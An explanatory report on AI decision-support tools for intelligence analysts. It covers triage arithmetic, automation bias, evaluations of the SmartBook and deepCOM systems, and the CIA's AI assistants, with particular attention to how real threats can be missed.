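# AI decision support for intelligence analysts: oversight, accountability and missed threats

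## How threat monitoring works and where a threat can be missed

Intelligence and homeland-security agencies collect far more text, imagery and intercepted communication than their staff can review. Several now use artificial intelligence (AI) for decision support, in which software searches, ranks, summarises or recommends, and a person makes the judgment. The material agencies collect includes tips from the public, classified reports and open-source intelligence, which is drawn from publicly or commercially available sources such as news and social media. Analysts look through it for signs of an attack, a coup or a military move and write up what they find in intelligence products, which are the reports and warnings an agency issues to officials.

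The argument for the software is that analysts have too much data to handle without it. According to the foreword to *AI and Strategic Decision Making* (2024), a report by CETaS, a security research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, assessors without AI "risk drowning in data" and failing to spot emerging risks. The argument against it is that by sorting what analysts read, the software also determines what they never see. Neither argument is a measurement, and testing them requires looking at where threats are missed. A miss is a real threat that the software does not flag, an analyst does not recognise, or an agency does not pass on.

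### From a post to a warning

Officials call the sequence of work the intelligence cycle. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* divides it into six steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. The CIA's *The intelligence cycle* lists five, leaving out evaluation, in which an agency checks its products for accuracy, bias and timeliness. In both versions, the work starts with a policymaker's question and ends with a report to a policymaker, which often prompts new questions. In practice, analysts often go back a step.

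In an invented case, an anonymous account on a messaging service posts a photograph of an electrical substation with a line of Russian slang meaning roughly that the lights go out on Friday. Whether an agency sees the post depends first on planning, because the priorities policymakers set determine what the agency collects. If policymakers have not asked about the power supply, the agency may not be monitoring the channel.

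A warning sign may never reach an agency, even if somebody has noticed it. Eight people died in a shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had blocked the attacker's account eight months earlier but did not alert the police, according to a November 2026 article on the Czech news site Novinky.cz, *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*. It is unknown whether the police would have acted on a report, but an agency's software cannot rank information that the agency does not have.

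Once the agency has the post, it processes it, which includes translation. Machine translation lets a team monitor channels in languages that none of its members reads, but it can also lose the meaning of slang. If a threat is translated literally as "the lights go out on Friday", an analyst who sees only the English has no reason to think it is anything other than a complaint about power cuts.

Next, an analyst has to find the post among everything else. In an ordinary database search, the analyst breaks a question into keywords and gets back the documents that contain most of them, regardless of how the words relate to each other. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Military Intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative built on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. The analyst types the whole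 question, and the software returns an answer along with the passages behind it. The demonstrator gave matching answers to two questions that spelled the name of a Syrian airfield differently, Al Shayrat and Ash Sha'irat, where a keyword search for one spelling could miss the other. It also tagged people, places and organisations automatically, but it sometimes put rare names in the wrong category, so it could mislabel a small village or a newly formed group.

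The next step is triage, which sorts incoming items by urgency to decide which ones a person reads first, or at all. CREST's *A Sea Change for Intelligence Analysis*, a guide from a British centre for research on security threats, describes a ranking tool called TIDE. An analyst reads some reports and scores them for interest. TIDE then works out which attributes (source, place, names, keywords) go with a high score, and ranks the unread reports. According to the guide, those near the bottom "might purposefully not be read at all". TIDE's developers biased its scoring upwards to make analysts less likely to skip something critical.

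In a trial with more than 450 invented intercepts about a terrorist plot in a European city, participants with TIDE scored 18% to 22% of the reports, compared with 65% for those without it, and saved 59 minutes on average. Most participants were postgraduate students, and several came from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. According to the guide, TIDE users identified a greater proportion of the plotters' messages. But the guide's figures are for accuracy, the share of all judgments that were right, which was 0.63 to 0.88 with the tool and 0.59 to 0.74 without it. Because most of the intercepts were harmless, a participant could have high accuracy and still miss several messages that mattered.

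A ranking that learns from past interest can also place a new threat too low. CSIS's *The Analytic Edge*, an older proposal from a Washington research institute, would have software recommend reports based on an analyst's portfolio and search history, much as a shop recommends books. The substation post would start near the bottom of such a ranking because it comes from a new account and concerns a target that nobody on the team has searched for. Practitioners raised a related worry at workshops in Washington and Canberra, recorded in *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) by SCSP and ASPI, an American and an Australian policy institute. They thought that a filter which keeps only the most relevant material also removes the loosely related reports that help analysts become experts and notice connections that others have undervalued.

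An analyst may then read a summary instead of the item. Nitzl and colleagues give an example in which the original sentence reports that an air strike on a small rebel-held town in north-western Syria, at about seven on a Tuesday morning, released an unidentified gas. The automatic summary keeps the air strike, the town's name and the gas, but drops the time, the region and the fact that rebels held the town. In their experiment, the researchers asked soldiers who controlled the area, so the summary had cut information that an analyst would need. Under other settings, the software added background from its training data that was not in the source. A summary of the substation post as "user complains about electricity" would be short and fluent but would omit the threat.

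Analysts working without AI can also miss evidence. SCSP and ASPI point out that a typical product rests on a few strong pieces of evidence, which people gather and weigh by hand, and that a report contradicting the main argument can easily be left out. They forecast, based on workshops rather than tests, that language models will help by processing more material at once and bringing up evidence against an established view.

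Even if an analyst recognises the post as a threat, the written report may not convey it clearly or in time. Software can draft the text and check the sourcing, but a language model can also produce plausible statements that have no support. Other teams then comment on the draft and editors revise it, which may make a clear warning vague. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, searched several years of unclassified National Intelligence Estimates, the joint assessments of the US agencies. Each contained a page explaining a graded scale of words from "remote" to "almost certainly", but the judgments seldom used those words and relied far more on ones like "could". An official who reads on Thursday that sabotage of the grid "could" occur has learned little about whether to post guards on Friday, and a report that arrives on Saturday is too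 late to help.

### What a filter finds and what it loses

The arithmetic of triage comes from signal detection theory, which grew out of military work on spotting aircraft by radar. Sensitivity is the share of real threats that a filter flags. McClelland calls it the hit rate, and other fields call it recall. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real threats. The base rate is the share of all monitored items that are real threats, which is very small in threat monitoring.

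Suppose that 20 of 1,000,000 items are threats, and that a filter has 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate. These numbers are invented.

| | Real threats | Harmless items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | about 10,000 | about 10,020 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 989,980 | about 989,980 |
| Total | 20 | 999,980 | 1,000,000 |

The filter catches 19 of the 20 threats, yet only about 0.2% of its flags are real. The base rate is so low, with 50,000 harmless items for every threat, that even a small error rate on harmless items produces far more false alarms than hits. McClelland makes the same point with a drug test that has 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate, in a company where 2% of staff use drugs. Among 1,000 employees, it flags 19 users and 49 non-users, so a positive result is right only 28% of the time, even though the base rate is a thousand times higher than in the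 monitoring example. Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci (2020), in *Machine Learning Against Terrorism*, argue that bulk collection combined with machine learning is unlikely to pinpoint terrorists before they attack.

An agency can increase the filter's sensitivity by lowering the score at which it flags an item, but this also increases false alarms. Signal detection theory separates this choice of threshold from the quality of the filter. One measure of quality is d′ (d-prime), calculated as z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A filter that flags items at random has a d′ of zero. McClelland's drug test has a d′ of about 3.3, which he calls extraordinary, and the invented filter's is about 4.0, so the example assumes a very good filter. If the scores of threats and of harmless items both follow bell curves of equal width,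 moving the same filter from 95% to 99% sensitivity raises its false-alarm rate from 1% to 5%. Reviewers would then have about 50,000 flags to check instead of 10,000, and the filter would catch, on average, less than one more threat.

A flag finds nothing until a person recognises what it points to. The share of threats that the whole system finds is

s × r + (1 − s) × u

where s is the share of threats that the filter flags, r is the chance that a reviewer recognises a flagged threat, and u is the chance that somebody finds an unflagged one in another way, for instance through a tip or a colleague's own search. With s = 0.95, r = 0.8 and u = 0, the system finds 76% of the threats, or about 15 of the 20. The filter loses one and the reviewers lose about four.

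If r drops to 0.5, the number of threats found falls to between 9 and 10, although the filter has not changed. Such a drop is plausible because a reviewer sees more than 500 harmless flags for each real one, and someone who closed every flag unread would be right 99.8% of the time. Tired reviewers skim, and those who trust the summary or risk score attached to an item accept it without opening the item.

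The value of u matters more when the filter is weak. Suppose plotters write in code and the filter's sensitivity falls to 60%. With r at 0.8, the system finds between 9 and 10 threats if u is zero, and 12 if u is 0.3, meaning that other routes find 30% of the threats the filter misses.

A fair comparison sets the filter against the share of threats that the same team would find without it. Analysts who read 10,000 items at random would find only about 0.2 threats on average, even if they recognised 90% of those they saw, but real analysts follow known groups, regions and accounts, and act on tips. If they continue these searches in full, the filter adds something whenever r is higher than the share they would find without it. If they give up the searches to work through flags, u falls towards zero and the filter has to make up for the whole loss. At r = 0.5 the system finds 47.5% of threats,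 so a team that used to find half of them would do slightly worse with the filter.

### Trusting the software too much or too little

Both r and u depend on how people treat the software. Automation bias is relying on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two kinds of error that follow from it.

An omission error is a failure to act because the aid raised no alert. Before the agency bought its ranking software, a duty analyst looked through the Russian-language channel every morning. Now she waits for alerts, so when the software gives the substation post a low score, nobody opens it until after the power has failed. Such errors lower u.

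A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the aid. The software labels a clip of an explosion as footage of an attack in progress, and an analyst issues a warning without checking the date, though a quick search would have shown that the clip is six years old. That is a false alarm. Wrong advice can also cause a miss, if the software labels a real threat as a song lyric and the analyst closes the file. (McClelland uses "omission" and "commission" more loosely, for any miss and any false alarm, whether or not a machine had a part in it.)

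Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, is rejecting an aid's advice when it deserves to be followed. For example, an analyst who has opened forty flags from the filter and found them all harmless might close the forty-first unread. But at a precision of 0.2%, even a good filter would be expected to produce forty harmless flags in a row. The analyst is treating a flag as a prediction of an attack, when it means only that the item is worth a look.

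The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 shows how hard it can be to tell these causes apart. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook the airliner for a fighter and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. McClelland points to the previous year, when the USS Stark failed to detect two incoming Iraqi missiles and 37 sailors died. He thinks this miss probably made commanders in the Persian Gulf more willing to risk a false alarm. The two explanations are compatible, because a crew afraid of another attack like the one on the Stark had a reason to distrust a system that identified the aircraft as civilian.

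People rely more on an aid when they are overloaded and when its output is hard to verify, according to earlier reviews summarised in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025). The paper itself reviewed 35 studies from fields including healthcare and psychology. Higher accuracy can make over-reliance worse, because users stop checking a system that is nearly always right. Triage closely matches these conditions. Almost every item the filter leaves unflagged is harmless, so analysts are constantly reassured that they can ignore those items. Kahn and colleagues tested how often military cadets followed wrong advice, and other researchers counted what people overlooked when an aid raised no alert, but these studies seldom tested working intelligence analysts.

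### Why an agency rarely knows its miss rate

An agency can measure its filter's precision from work it already does, since reviewers read the flagged items and record which ones were real threats. To calculate sensitivity, the agency would need to know the total number of threats, including any in the unflagged items that nobody read.

SCSP and ASPI suggest that people spot-check randomly selected inputs. Spot checks can expose a filter that fails often, but they are likely to miss rare threats. In the worked example, one threat lies among about 990,000 unflagged items, so a random sample of 10,000 has a 1% chance of containing it. Even if the filter had missed ten of the 20 threats, a sample of that size would contain none of them about nine times in ten. At the usual 95% confidence, finding no threats in the sample would show only that the filter had missed no more than about 300, a limit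 too high to help an agency worried about 20.

An agency finds out about only some of the threats it misses. An attack may reveal that a warning sign went unread, but a plot that is abandoned leaves no trace, so the agency never learns that it missed one. The National Research Council's *Learning and Evaluation* (2011), part of a study on improving American intelligence analysis, points out that a prediction can also prevent the event it predicts. If a warning sends guards to a substation and nothing happens, the agency cannot easily tell whether the guards prevented an attack or the warning was a false alarm. Secrecy makes missed threats harder to study, because examining a failure openly may expose sources.

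Agencies may not want their accuracy scored. McClelland writes that forecasters in many professions are reluctant to keep scores, or at least to publish them, and that the American standard for analysis holds analysts to account for their process rather than their accuracy. Without published scores, outsiders judge forecasters by a few spectacular failures. He suspects that such failures also shift the threshold for issuing a warning. The missed attacks of September 2001 were followed by the false alarm over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, and, in his account, terrorism analysts learned that they would be blamed more for a miss than for a long run of false alarms. An agency that responds this way changes how often it warns, but may be no better at telling threats from harmless items.

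Some of this can be fixed. McClelland proposes that analysts attach a probability or a graded term to each prediction and that other people score the results later, which would take analysts little extra time. Dutch weather forecasters became markedly more accurate within a year of receiving feedback on their probability forecasts. Parts of the Canadian intelligence community have tried something similar, and David Mandel, a Canadian defence researcher, told the National Research Council that simple training had brought a significant improvement with little disruption. These scores cover only the judgments that analysts made. To learn about threats missed in posts that nobody opened, an agency would have to plant test threats in its own stream and count how many were detected. Even then, it would learn only about the kinds of threat its testers had thought of.

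## SmartBook and deepCOM: AI tools for reading the news

Intelligence analysts or soldiers have tested two research tools for reading news, SmartBook in the United States and deepCOM in Germany, in published studies. In the SmartBook study, people rated and corrected machine-written reports, while in the deepCOM study soldiers answered questions about a well-known event. Neither test involved finding a concealed threat, so the results mainly show how much such tools help with ordinary reading, though they also give some idea of what the tools leave out.

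Tools of this kind usually use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software retrieves passages from a collection of articles and a language model then writes an answer from them. To find the passages, many systems use a model that turns each one into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software converts the analyst's question in the same way and picks the passages with the closest embeddings. If the software ranks a new report too low, the language model cannot use it.

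### How SmartBook builds a report

*SMARTBOOK* (Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that drafts situation reports, which set out the state of a crisis, the risks and the views of those involved. One of the researchers worked at the US Army's research laboratory, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, supported the work. The paper's main example is the war in Ukraine. SmartBook was a way around a limit of GPT-4, then a leading model. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether Russia was positioning forces for further action in Ukraine, it replied that it could not provide real-time information.

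The program first divides the news into two-week periods and groups short daily news summaries by their wording. Words that are frequent in one text and rare in the others count for more, so "Dnipro" is more useful than "said" for separating stories. Each large group becomes a chapter about one major event. A small language model writes a short headline for the chapter, and the program searches Google News for that headline to find more articles.

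GPT-4 then reads the articles and writes questions about the event, such as why an army attacked a certain city or what might follow. It does this several times to get a variety of questions, and another model removes the duplicates. The remaining questions become the section headings.

To answer a question, a third model searches the articles in short pieces and marks sentences that seem to contain an answer, called "claims". Because this model sometimes assigns high confidence to wrong answers, another model scores each passage from 0 to 1 on how well it answers the question. The program keeps the five highest-scoring passages, and GPT-4 summarises them with citations. The analyst can choose a summary of two or three sentences, four to six sentences, or two paragraphs, and can open each claim to see its source article and a rating of the publisher's political bias.

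A small but important report could drop out at any of these steps. Suppose a local newspaper mentions strangers photographing a substation. If no other article that fortnight resembles it, the report may never join a chapter. If it does join one, on power cuts, GPT-4 may not write a question that the report answers. Even if GPT-4 does, the report has to score among the top five passages. The search for extra articles does not solve this, because it looks for more coverage of events that the program has already identified as major.

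### What ten analysts wanted from it

Gangi Reddy and colleagues interviewed ten military analysts with one to ten years' experience writing intelligence reports. Seven of them rarely used language models. Nine thought AI could improve their work as well as speed it up, by helping with research and ideas. Eight held software to much the same standard as a colleague, judging it by whether it gave dependable information, showed its reasoning and relied on facts they could verify.

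The analysts disagreed about how much control they wanted. Four wanted to influence everything from the choice of sources to the report's narrative. The other six were content to let the software follow standard procedure and to check its work as they would a junior colleague's. But a junior colleague can explain which articles they read and why they set some aside. SmartBook's citations show only what the program used, so an analyst checking the report can't easily see what it rejected.

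In design sessions, the same ten analysts worked through a storyboard of how they write a report. They asked for sources they could trace, a choice of how much detail to see, and an interface that followed their usual order of work. The researchers built these features into SmartBook and asked the ten to try it. All ten found the main features without help and agreed that the program would be useful for writing situation reports. Eight considered its information accurate and reliable. Since these analysts had helped design the program, they were more likely to approve of it than people who had not.

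The analysts examined the sources closely at first, but during the trial they came to trust the program more and checked less as they became familiar with it. Three said they would need to do further research before trusting it, three said they would not, and two said it depended on how much harm wrong information could do. The analysts relaxed their checks after using the program only briefly and without knowing its error rate, which is how automation bias can begin.

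### How accurate and complete the reports were

For a more detailed review, the researchers recruited six students with experience in language processing and one senior analyst with a decade in the field. The students judged that at least 82% of 125 questions had some strategic value. They also rated the usefulness of 50 summaries on a scale of 1 to 5. SmartBook averaged 4.17, compared with 3.83 for a language model with web search and 3.77 for a model that received whole articles without first extracting claims. Extracting claims seems to have helped, but the ratings are students' opinions of what an analyst would find useful.

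About 97% of sentences had a citation, but when the researchers used another model to check them, the cited passages fully supported only about seven sentences in ten (a citation recall of 69.2%). Citation precision, which falls when a citation is irrelevant, was 64.7%. One of the paper's example summaries stated that a missile strike on Dnipro had killed nine people, "including a 15-year old girl, Kyrylo Tymoshenko". Tymoshenko was a senior male official in the Ukrainian president's office, and was presumably the source of the casualty figure. A reader who knew Ukrainian politics would notice the mistake at once, but others might copy the name into a report.

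The senior analyst then edited 94 summaries until they met professional standards. Only 15% needed no changes. The analyst deleted little (2.3%) but added a lot (49.6%), including tactical details and conclusions. In a summary about exploding drones, for example, the analyst added that the drones were cheap enough to use in large numbers and that their use might mean Moscow was running low on long-range missiles.

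The analyst found that more than half of the faulty summaries were incomplete, 18.6% were inaccurate and 14.6% contained irrelevant material. Gangi Reddy and colleagues counted a summary as incomplete when it left out important information from the passages given to the model. They suggest that incompleteness can be seen as caution, because the program does not go beyond limited data, but this is hard to accept when the model had the missing information. The analyst compared each summary only with the passages that the program had selected, so the error count does not include reports that it had dropped earlier.

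### What later systems changed

SmartBook is now mainly of historical interest. Its researchers acknowledged that it did not assess whether news sources were credible or ensure that summaries matched their sources, and that it did not yet combine news in several languages.

Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri (2025), in *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting*, kept the basic plan but changed several steps. Humanitarian documents are often long and cover many subjects, so their program first cuts each one into four-sentence paragraphs. It then uses embeddings to group these paragraphs by meaning, whereas SmartBook compared words. A detail deep in a long document is therefore more likely to be grouped with related material. In a test on 1,117 documents about 13 events, citation precision and recall were both above 76%, somewhat better than SmartBook's,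 though the two systems were tested on different material.

They also added a second model to reject unsuitable questions. Based on advice from aid workers, they set it to remove questions about political causes or blame, the distant past or future, and places outside the country concerned. These rules make sense for a report on who needs food and shelter, but an intelligence agency that used them would lose questions about who carried out an attack, what might happen next year and whether a neighbouring state was involved.

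Newer work also covers more languages. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared test in which 13 teams built systems to search Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian news or write reports from it. Shared tests make systems easier to compare because every team works from the same articles.

Better writing does not make up for gaps in the source material. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared situation reports that recent models wrote from social media posts about five disasters with reports by professional aid organisations. It checked each report for 15 kinds of information, such as casualties, shelter and funding. By this measure, the best set of machine reports on Cyclone Idai was about as complete as the human reports, scoring 0.827 out of 1 against 0.821. However, three other models acting as judges rated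 the human reports higher.

However, across the three main disasters, the machine reports contained only 5.4% to 11.0% of the figures that officials published the same day. Most of the official figures were missing from the posts. Kumar's number-matching program found 14.3% to 19.6% of them there, and even that was too high, because a manual check of 25 matches confirmed only four. Between 85% and 90% of the figures in the machine reports could be traced to a post, so an analyst who checked every citation would find few invented numbers but could still miss most of the official figures.

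### The deepCOM experiment

The SmartBook researchers did not compare analysts with and without the program. Nitzl and colleagues at the German armed forces' university in Munich did run that kind of comparison, although their participants were soldiers who were still studying. They tested deepCOM, a demonstrator from the German start-up Aleph Alpha that combined the AI search, automatic summaries and name tagging described earlier. The summaries reduced each paragraph to one sentence, which cut a text to between a third and a half of its length. The tool could also show the tagged places on a map.

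The researchers loaded the tool with 50 news texts from April 2017, when sarin gas killed at least 86 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. Western governments said the Syrian air force had dropped the gas, and the United States responded to the attack by firing cruise missiles at a Syrian airfield. Syria, Russia and Iran said a conventional bomb had hit a rebel store of poison gas. About a third of the texts were directly useful, a third mentioned the attack only in passing, for example in stock market news, and a third were unrelated. All 50 contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", so a search for those two terms could not separate the useful texts from the rest. The distractions included an article about food bikes in Berlin and a piece from a satirical website.

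The researchers randomly assigned 30 volunteers, all soldiers studying for a master's degree in intelligence and security, to two groups. After excluding one person for technical reasons, they had 14 soldiers with the AI functions and 15 without. The group without AI used the same screen with an ordinary keyword search, saw the first words of each paragraph instead of summaries, and had no tags.

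The soldiers had 25 minutes to answer 21 questions in their own words, citing at least one source for each. They then had five minutes to judge how likely 19 statements were. To set the standard, seven military intelligence experts, who had been soldiers for an average of 21.5 years, did the same task without the AI functions or a time limit. They took 3 hours and 49 minutes on average. The researchers turned the experts' answers into a marking scheme that gave between one and three points for each question.

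The soldiers with AI scored 18.2 points on average, and those without it scored 11.5. A gap this large would be unlikely if the tool had no effect (p = 0.007). The table shows where the gap came from.

| Subject of the questions | With AI | Keyword search | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place, time and control of the area | 3.57 | 2.47 | 0.002 |
| Evidence for and against a gas release | 2.50 | 2.20 | 0.365 |
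| Casualties and damage | 3.57 | 2.13 | below 0.001 |
| Whom each country blamed | 2.14 | 1.40 | 0.061 |
| How each side explained the release | 1.71 | 1.00 | 0.219 |
| Target and means of the US strike | 3.21 | 1.40 | 0.053 |
| Reactions to the US strike | 1.50 | 0.87 | 0.378 |

The clearest gains were on questions with short factual answers, such as how many people the attack had injured. Nitzl and colleagues found no significant benefit on questions that needed a longer argument, and concluded that the tool helps less as information becomes more complex and ambiguous.

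That conclusion may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Two of the three sets of complex questions came late in the test, when many soldiers in both groups were running out of time. The AI group also scored higher on all three sets, and with so few people a real benefit could easily go undetected. The best evidence for the conclusion comes from the questions about whether there had been a gas release, which came early and on which the AI group was only 0.3 points ahead.

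### Probability and confidence

In the second part, the soldiers rated each statement on NATO's five-point scale from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely". The mean distance between their ratings and the experts' average was 0.85 with AI and 1.04 without it (p = 0.047), a difference that only just meets the usual threshold for significance. By subject, the difference was significant for the type of gas and for American intentions, but not for the other four subjects. Those four included how Syria and Russia might react next, a kind of judgment that warning depends on heavily.

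One statement was that the gas had been something other than sarin, chlorine or a mixture of the two. Almost all the experts considered this highly unlikely, and the AI group mostly agreed. The keyword group rated it "unlikely". In a warning report, this difference could affect how seriously officials take a possibility.

The soldiers also rated their confidence as low, moderate or high, given the quality of their sources. The AI group gave better answers but was no more confident than the other group, which is mildly reassuring about automation bias. Nitzl and colleagues had expected the AI group to be more confident, and suggest that soldiers in both groups felt they had not had time to read everything. The experts, who had no time limit, were more confident, averaging 2.38 on the three-point scale compared with 2.02 for the soldiers.

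### Two questions with no answer

Two of the 21 questions were trick questions. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike, and the right answer was "none". The other asked what signs there were of a conventional explosion without a release of poison gas. An acceptable answer was "nothing", since even the Russian account included a gas release, from the bombed store.

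The AI search got both wrong. Nitzl and colleagues explain that the model always finds a passage that could answer the question. The texts named many countries that had reacted to the strike, for example, so the model could return one of those. The tool displays the passage beside its answer, so a careful user can catch the error, but only by reading the passage and noticing that it does not support the answer.

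The soldiers did not necessarily repeat the mistakes. Nitzl and colleagues report that the AI group did better than the keyword group on every item except the nineteenth. If the items follow the order of the questionnaire, the nineteenth concerned Germany's reaction to the strike. In that case the AI group was ahead on both trick questions, and at least some of its members must have found the right answer in spite of the search. The comparison is hard to interpret further because the question about other nations came near the end, and some of the keyword group may not have reached it.

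In threat monitoring, the right answer is usually "nothing". Suppose an analyst asks every morning whether there are signs of a planned attack on each of 100 power stations, and real signs appear once a month, for one station. Over 30 days, the right answer to 2,999 of the analyst's 3,000 questions is "no". A tool that always returns a passage would produce 2,999 false alarms, enough to make most analysts stop opening the passages.

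The same fault can produce false reassurance. If an analyst asks for evidence that a troop movement is only an exercise, the tool will search for a passage that supports this, and an official denial would count as support. The analyst may then close the case. Asking for evidence on both sides would be safer, but an analyst in a hurry may ask only about the explanation that seems most likely.

Allowing the software to answer "none" would remove many false alarms but create another way to miss a threat, because the software can also find nothing when the relevant post is in coded language. An agency would need to know how often that happens. Two questions put to a 2024 demonstration system cannot establish the rate, and they are weak evidence of how often current models make the opposite mistake of reporting something when there is nothing relevant to find.

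### How far the German result applies

The tool probably helped these soldiers, but the groups had only 14 and 15 people, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger than the measured 6.7 points. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and their spread, runs from about 2 to 12 points.

The experiment also used a single scenario, which was easy compared with threat monitoring. The soldiers knew that an attack had happened and received a list of what to find out. A third of the texts were directly relevant, compared with one threat in every 50,000 items in the earlier worked example. Nitzl and colleagues point out that keyword search works for 50 texts but might fail with thousands, so the advantage of AI could grow with the amount of material. The number of relevant items that an AI search ranks too low could also grow, but the experiment did not test for this.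 Any language model trained after 2017 may also have learned about Khan Shaykhun in training, which it could not have done for an event that happened yesterday.

The soldiers were 26.6 years old on average and were not experienced analysts. Nitzl and colleagues assume that experienced analysts would benefit even more. It is also plausible that they would benefit less, because they already know which sources to read first and have less need for a summary. The experiment cannot show which is right, because the seven experts never used the AI functions.

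Because the experts set the standard, soldiers earned points for agreeing with them and gained nothing for finding something they had missed. The researchers acknowledge that the AI group might have beaten the experts on some questions without the scores showing it. This is a serious limit for studying missed threats, since the test could not detect the kind of discovery agencies hope AI will make.

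One of the four researchers, Sascha Krstanovic, worked for Aleph Alpha, the company that developed the tool. The article gives his employer but declares no commercial or financial relationship that could be seen as a conflict of interest. Random assignment and published scores make it harder for a conflict of interest to affect the result, but it could still influence the choice of scenario and questions or the marking of written answers. The article does not mention whether the markers knew which group had written each answer. A replication by researchers unconnected to the company would be more convincing.

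The claim about speed has the least support. In the first version of the paper, Nitzl and colleagues inferred a "massive time saving" from the difference between the experts' 3 hours and 49 minutes and the AI group's 30 minutes. The published article says only that AI can lead to time savings. But the researchers stopped both the AI group and the keyword group at 30 minutes, so the experiment does not show how long either would have needed to match the experts. It does show that soldiers with AI got more right than the keyword group in the same time.

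Participants rated deepCOM 86 out of 100 for ease of use, where 68 is average. Of its three functions, they liked the summaries best (4.2 out of 5), followed by the search (3.4) and the tags (3.1). Three participants had planned to use the tags to find relevant texts but gave up, partly because the software had labelled people as places. The experiment tested the three functions together, so it can't show which of them raised the scores.

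### Newer trials with analysts

Published trials with working intelligence analysts are still rare. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the research, finds that developers demonstrate new systems much faster than anyone evaluates them, and that evaluation with human analysts "remains largely absent". It nevertheless presents the evidence that the tools are useful as substantial.

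*Evaluating Automated Summarization with Analyst Memories* (2025), published by the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, an American research centre, did involve intelligence analysts. They read either full texts or automatic summaries and recalled them a day later. Those who had read full texts remembered more details. Material from summaries more often ended up in broad statements about several documents. This was a feasibility study, and the researchers thought the method needed adjusting. If the effect is real, it matters for warning, because analysts often connect two reports through a small detail, such as a name or a date, that seemed unimportant in the first one.

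Some of this work is still at an early stage. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) describes a Brazilian pilot in which four air force image analysts answered ten questions from a technical manual and wrote a reconnaissance report by hand. The researchers compared the analysts' results with those of language models running without an internet connection. They left testing analysts working with the AI to a later stage, so the pilot cannot show whether the assistant improves analysts' reports.

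There is better data on financial analysts, whose forecasts can be checked against events. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu studied the effects of an AI platform that the data company FactSet launched in 2023. Analysts who adopted it used 40% more distinct sources, covered 34% more topics and produced more timely reports, but their forecast errors rose by 59%. Xue and colleagues attribute this increase to the difficulty of combining a wider mix of information, especially under a heavy workload. Financial forecasting differs from threat warning in many ways, but the result fits the German experiment, in which AI helped most with finding facts and helped little with judgments about what Syria and Russia would do next.

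*Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research institute RAND for the US Air Force, examines how to introduce such tools. Sense-making here means combining information from several kinds of intelligence, especially to find and track targets. RAND mapped how the Air Force does this work, identified the main difficulties, assessed which kinds of AI might help and examined the risks of a hypothetical AI system. Its recommendations rest on this analysis and on expert judgment, not on a measured comparison of analysts with and without AI.

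Warren and colleagues argue that analysts should learn the limits of a system's training data so they can anticipate its errors. An analyst who knows that a translation model was trained on little Russian slang, for example, would have reason to check the original of an odd message. The researchers also found that people in the Air Force were tired of new tools. They advise the Air Force to adopt fewer, choose ones that fit existing ways of working and insist that they need less training support.

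They also warn that analysts may lose skills they no longer practise, and suggest building datasets that analysts can use to train themselves to recognise useful information.

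## The CIA's AI assistants and its first machine-written report

The CIA already gives its analysts software that does much the same work as the tools in those trials. The public knows about it from speeches, news stories and essays, mostly by current and former intelligence officers. These sources describe what the software does and what the agency plans for it, but include no measurements of how analysts perform with it.

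### From a chatbot to "coworkers"

Osiris, one of the CIA's AI tools, uses large language models to summarise open-source material in bulk, and analysts can question it through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*. A paper from the Aspen Institute (2024) gives Osiris as the most vivid example of the agency's use of AI for triage, translation and transcription. Software was therefore already handling steps at which the invented substation post could be lost.

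In September 2024, SCSP and ASPI reported that some managers of analysis in the American and Australian agencies had banned or severely limited generative AI. The agencies worried about the technology's faults and the lack of clear legal guidance, and some people doubted it could add much to the work of highly trained experts.

The CIA has since expanded its use of AI. Israel Soong, deputy director of its Office of AI, listed an AI literacy programme for thousands of officers, a chatbot and agreements with four large cloud providers, according to MeriTalk's *CIA Enters Scale Phase of AI Adoption*. The agency can sometimes offer its staff a new model within seven to ten days of its release. Analysts benefit from getting better models sooner, but an error rate measured on one model may not hold for the next, and ten days is very little time to measure how often a model misses rare threats.

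Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said at an event in Washington on 9 April 2026 that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year. The projects included processing large datasets and translating languages, according to *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), a Politico story reposted by Simple News Channel. The number of projects does not show how many analysts use the results.

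Ellis said all of the agency's analytic platforms would have AI "coworkers" within about two years. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* lists their tasks. They would draft key judgments (the main conclusions of an intelligence product), edit text for clarity, and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, the rules analysts follow on sourcing, stating confidence and weighing alternatives. They would also help with triage and flag trends for analysts to examine. Within a decade, officers would manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own.

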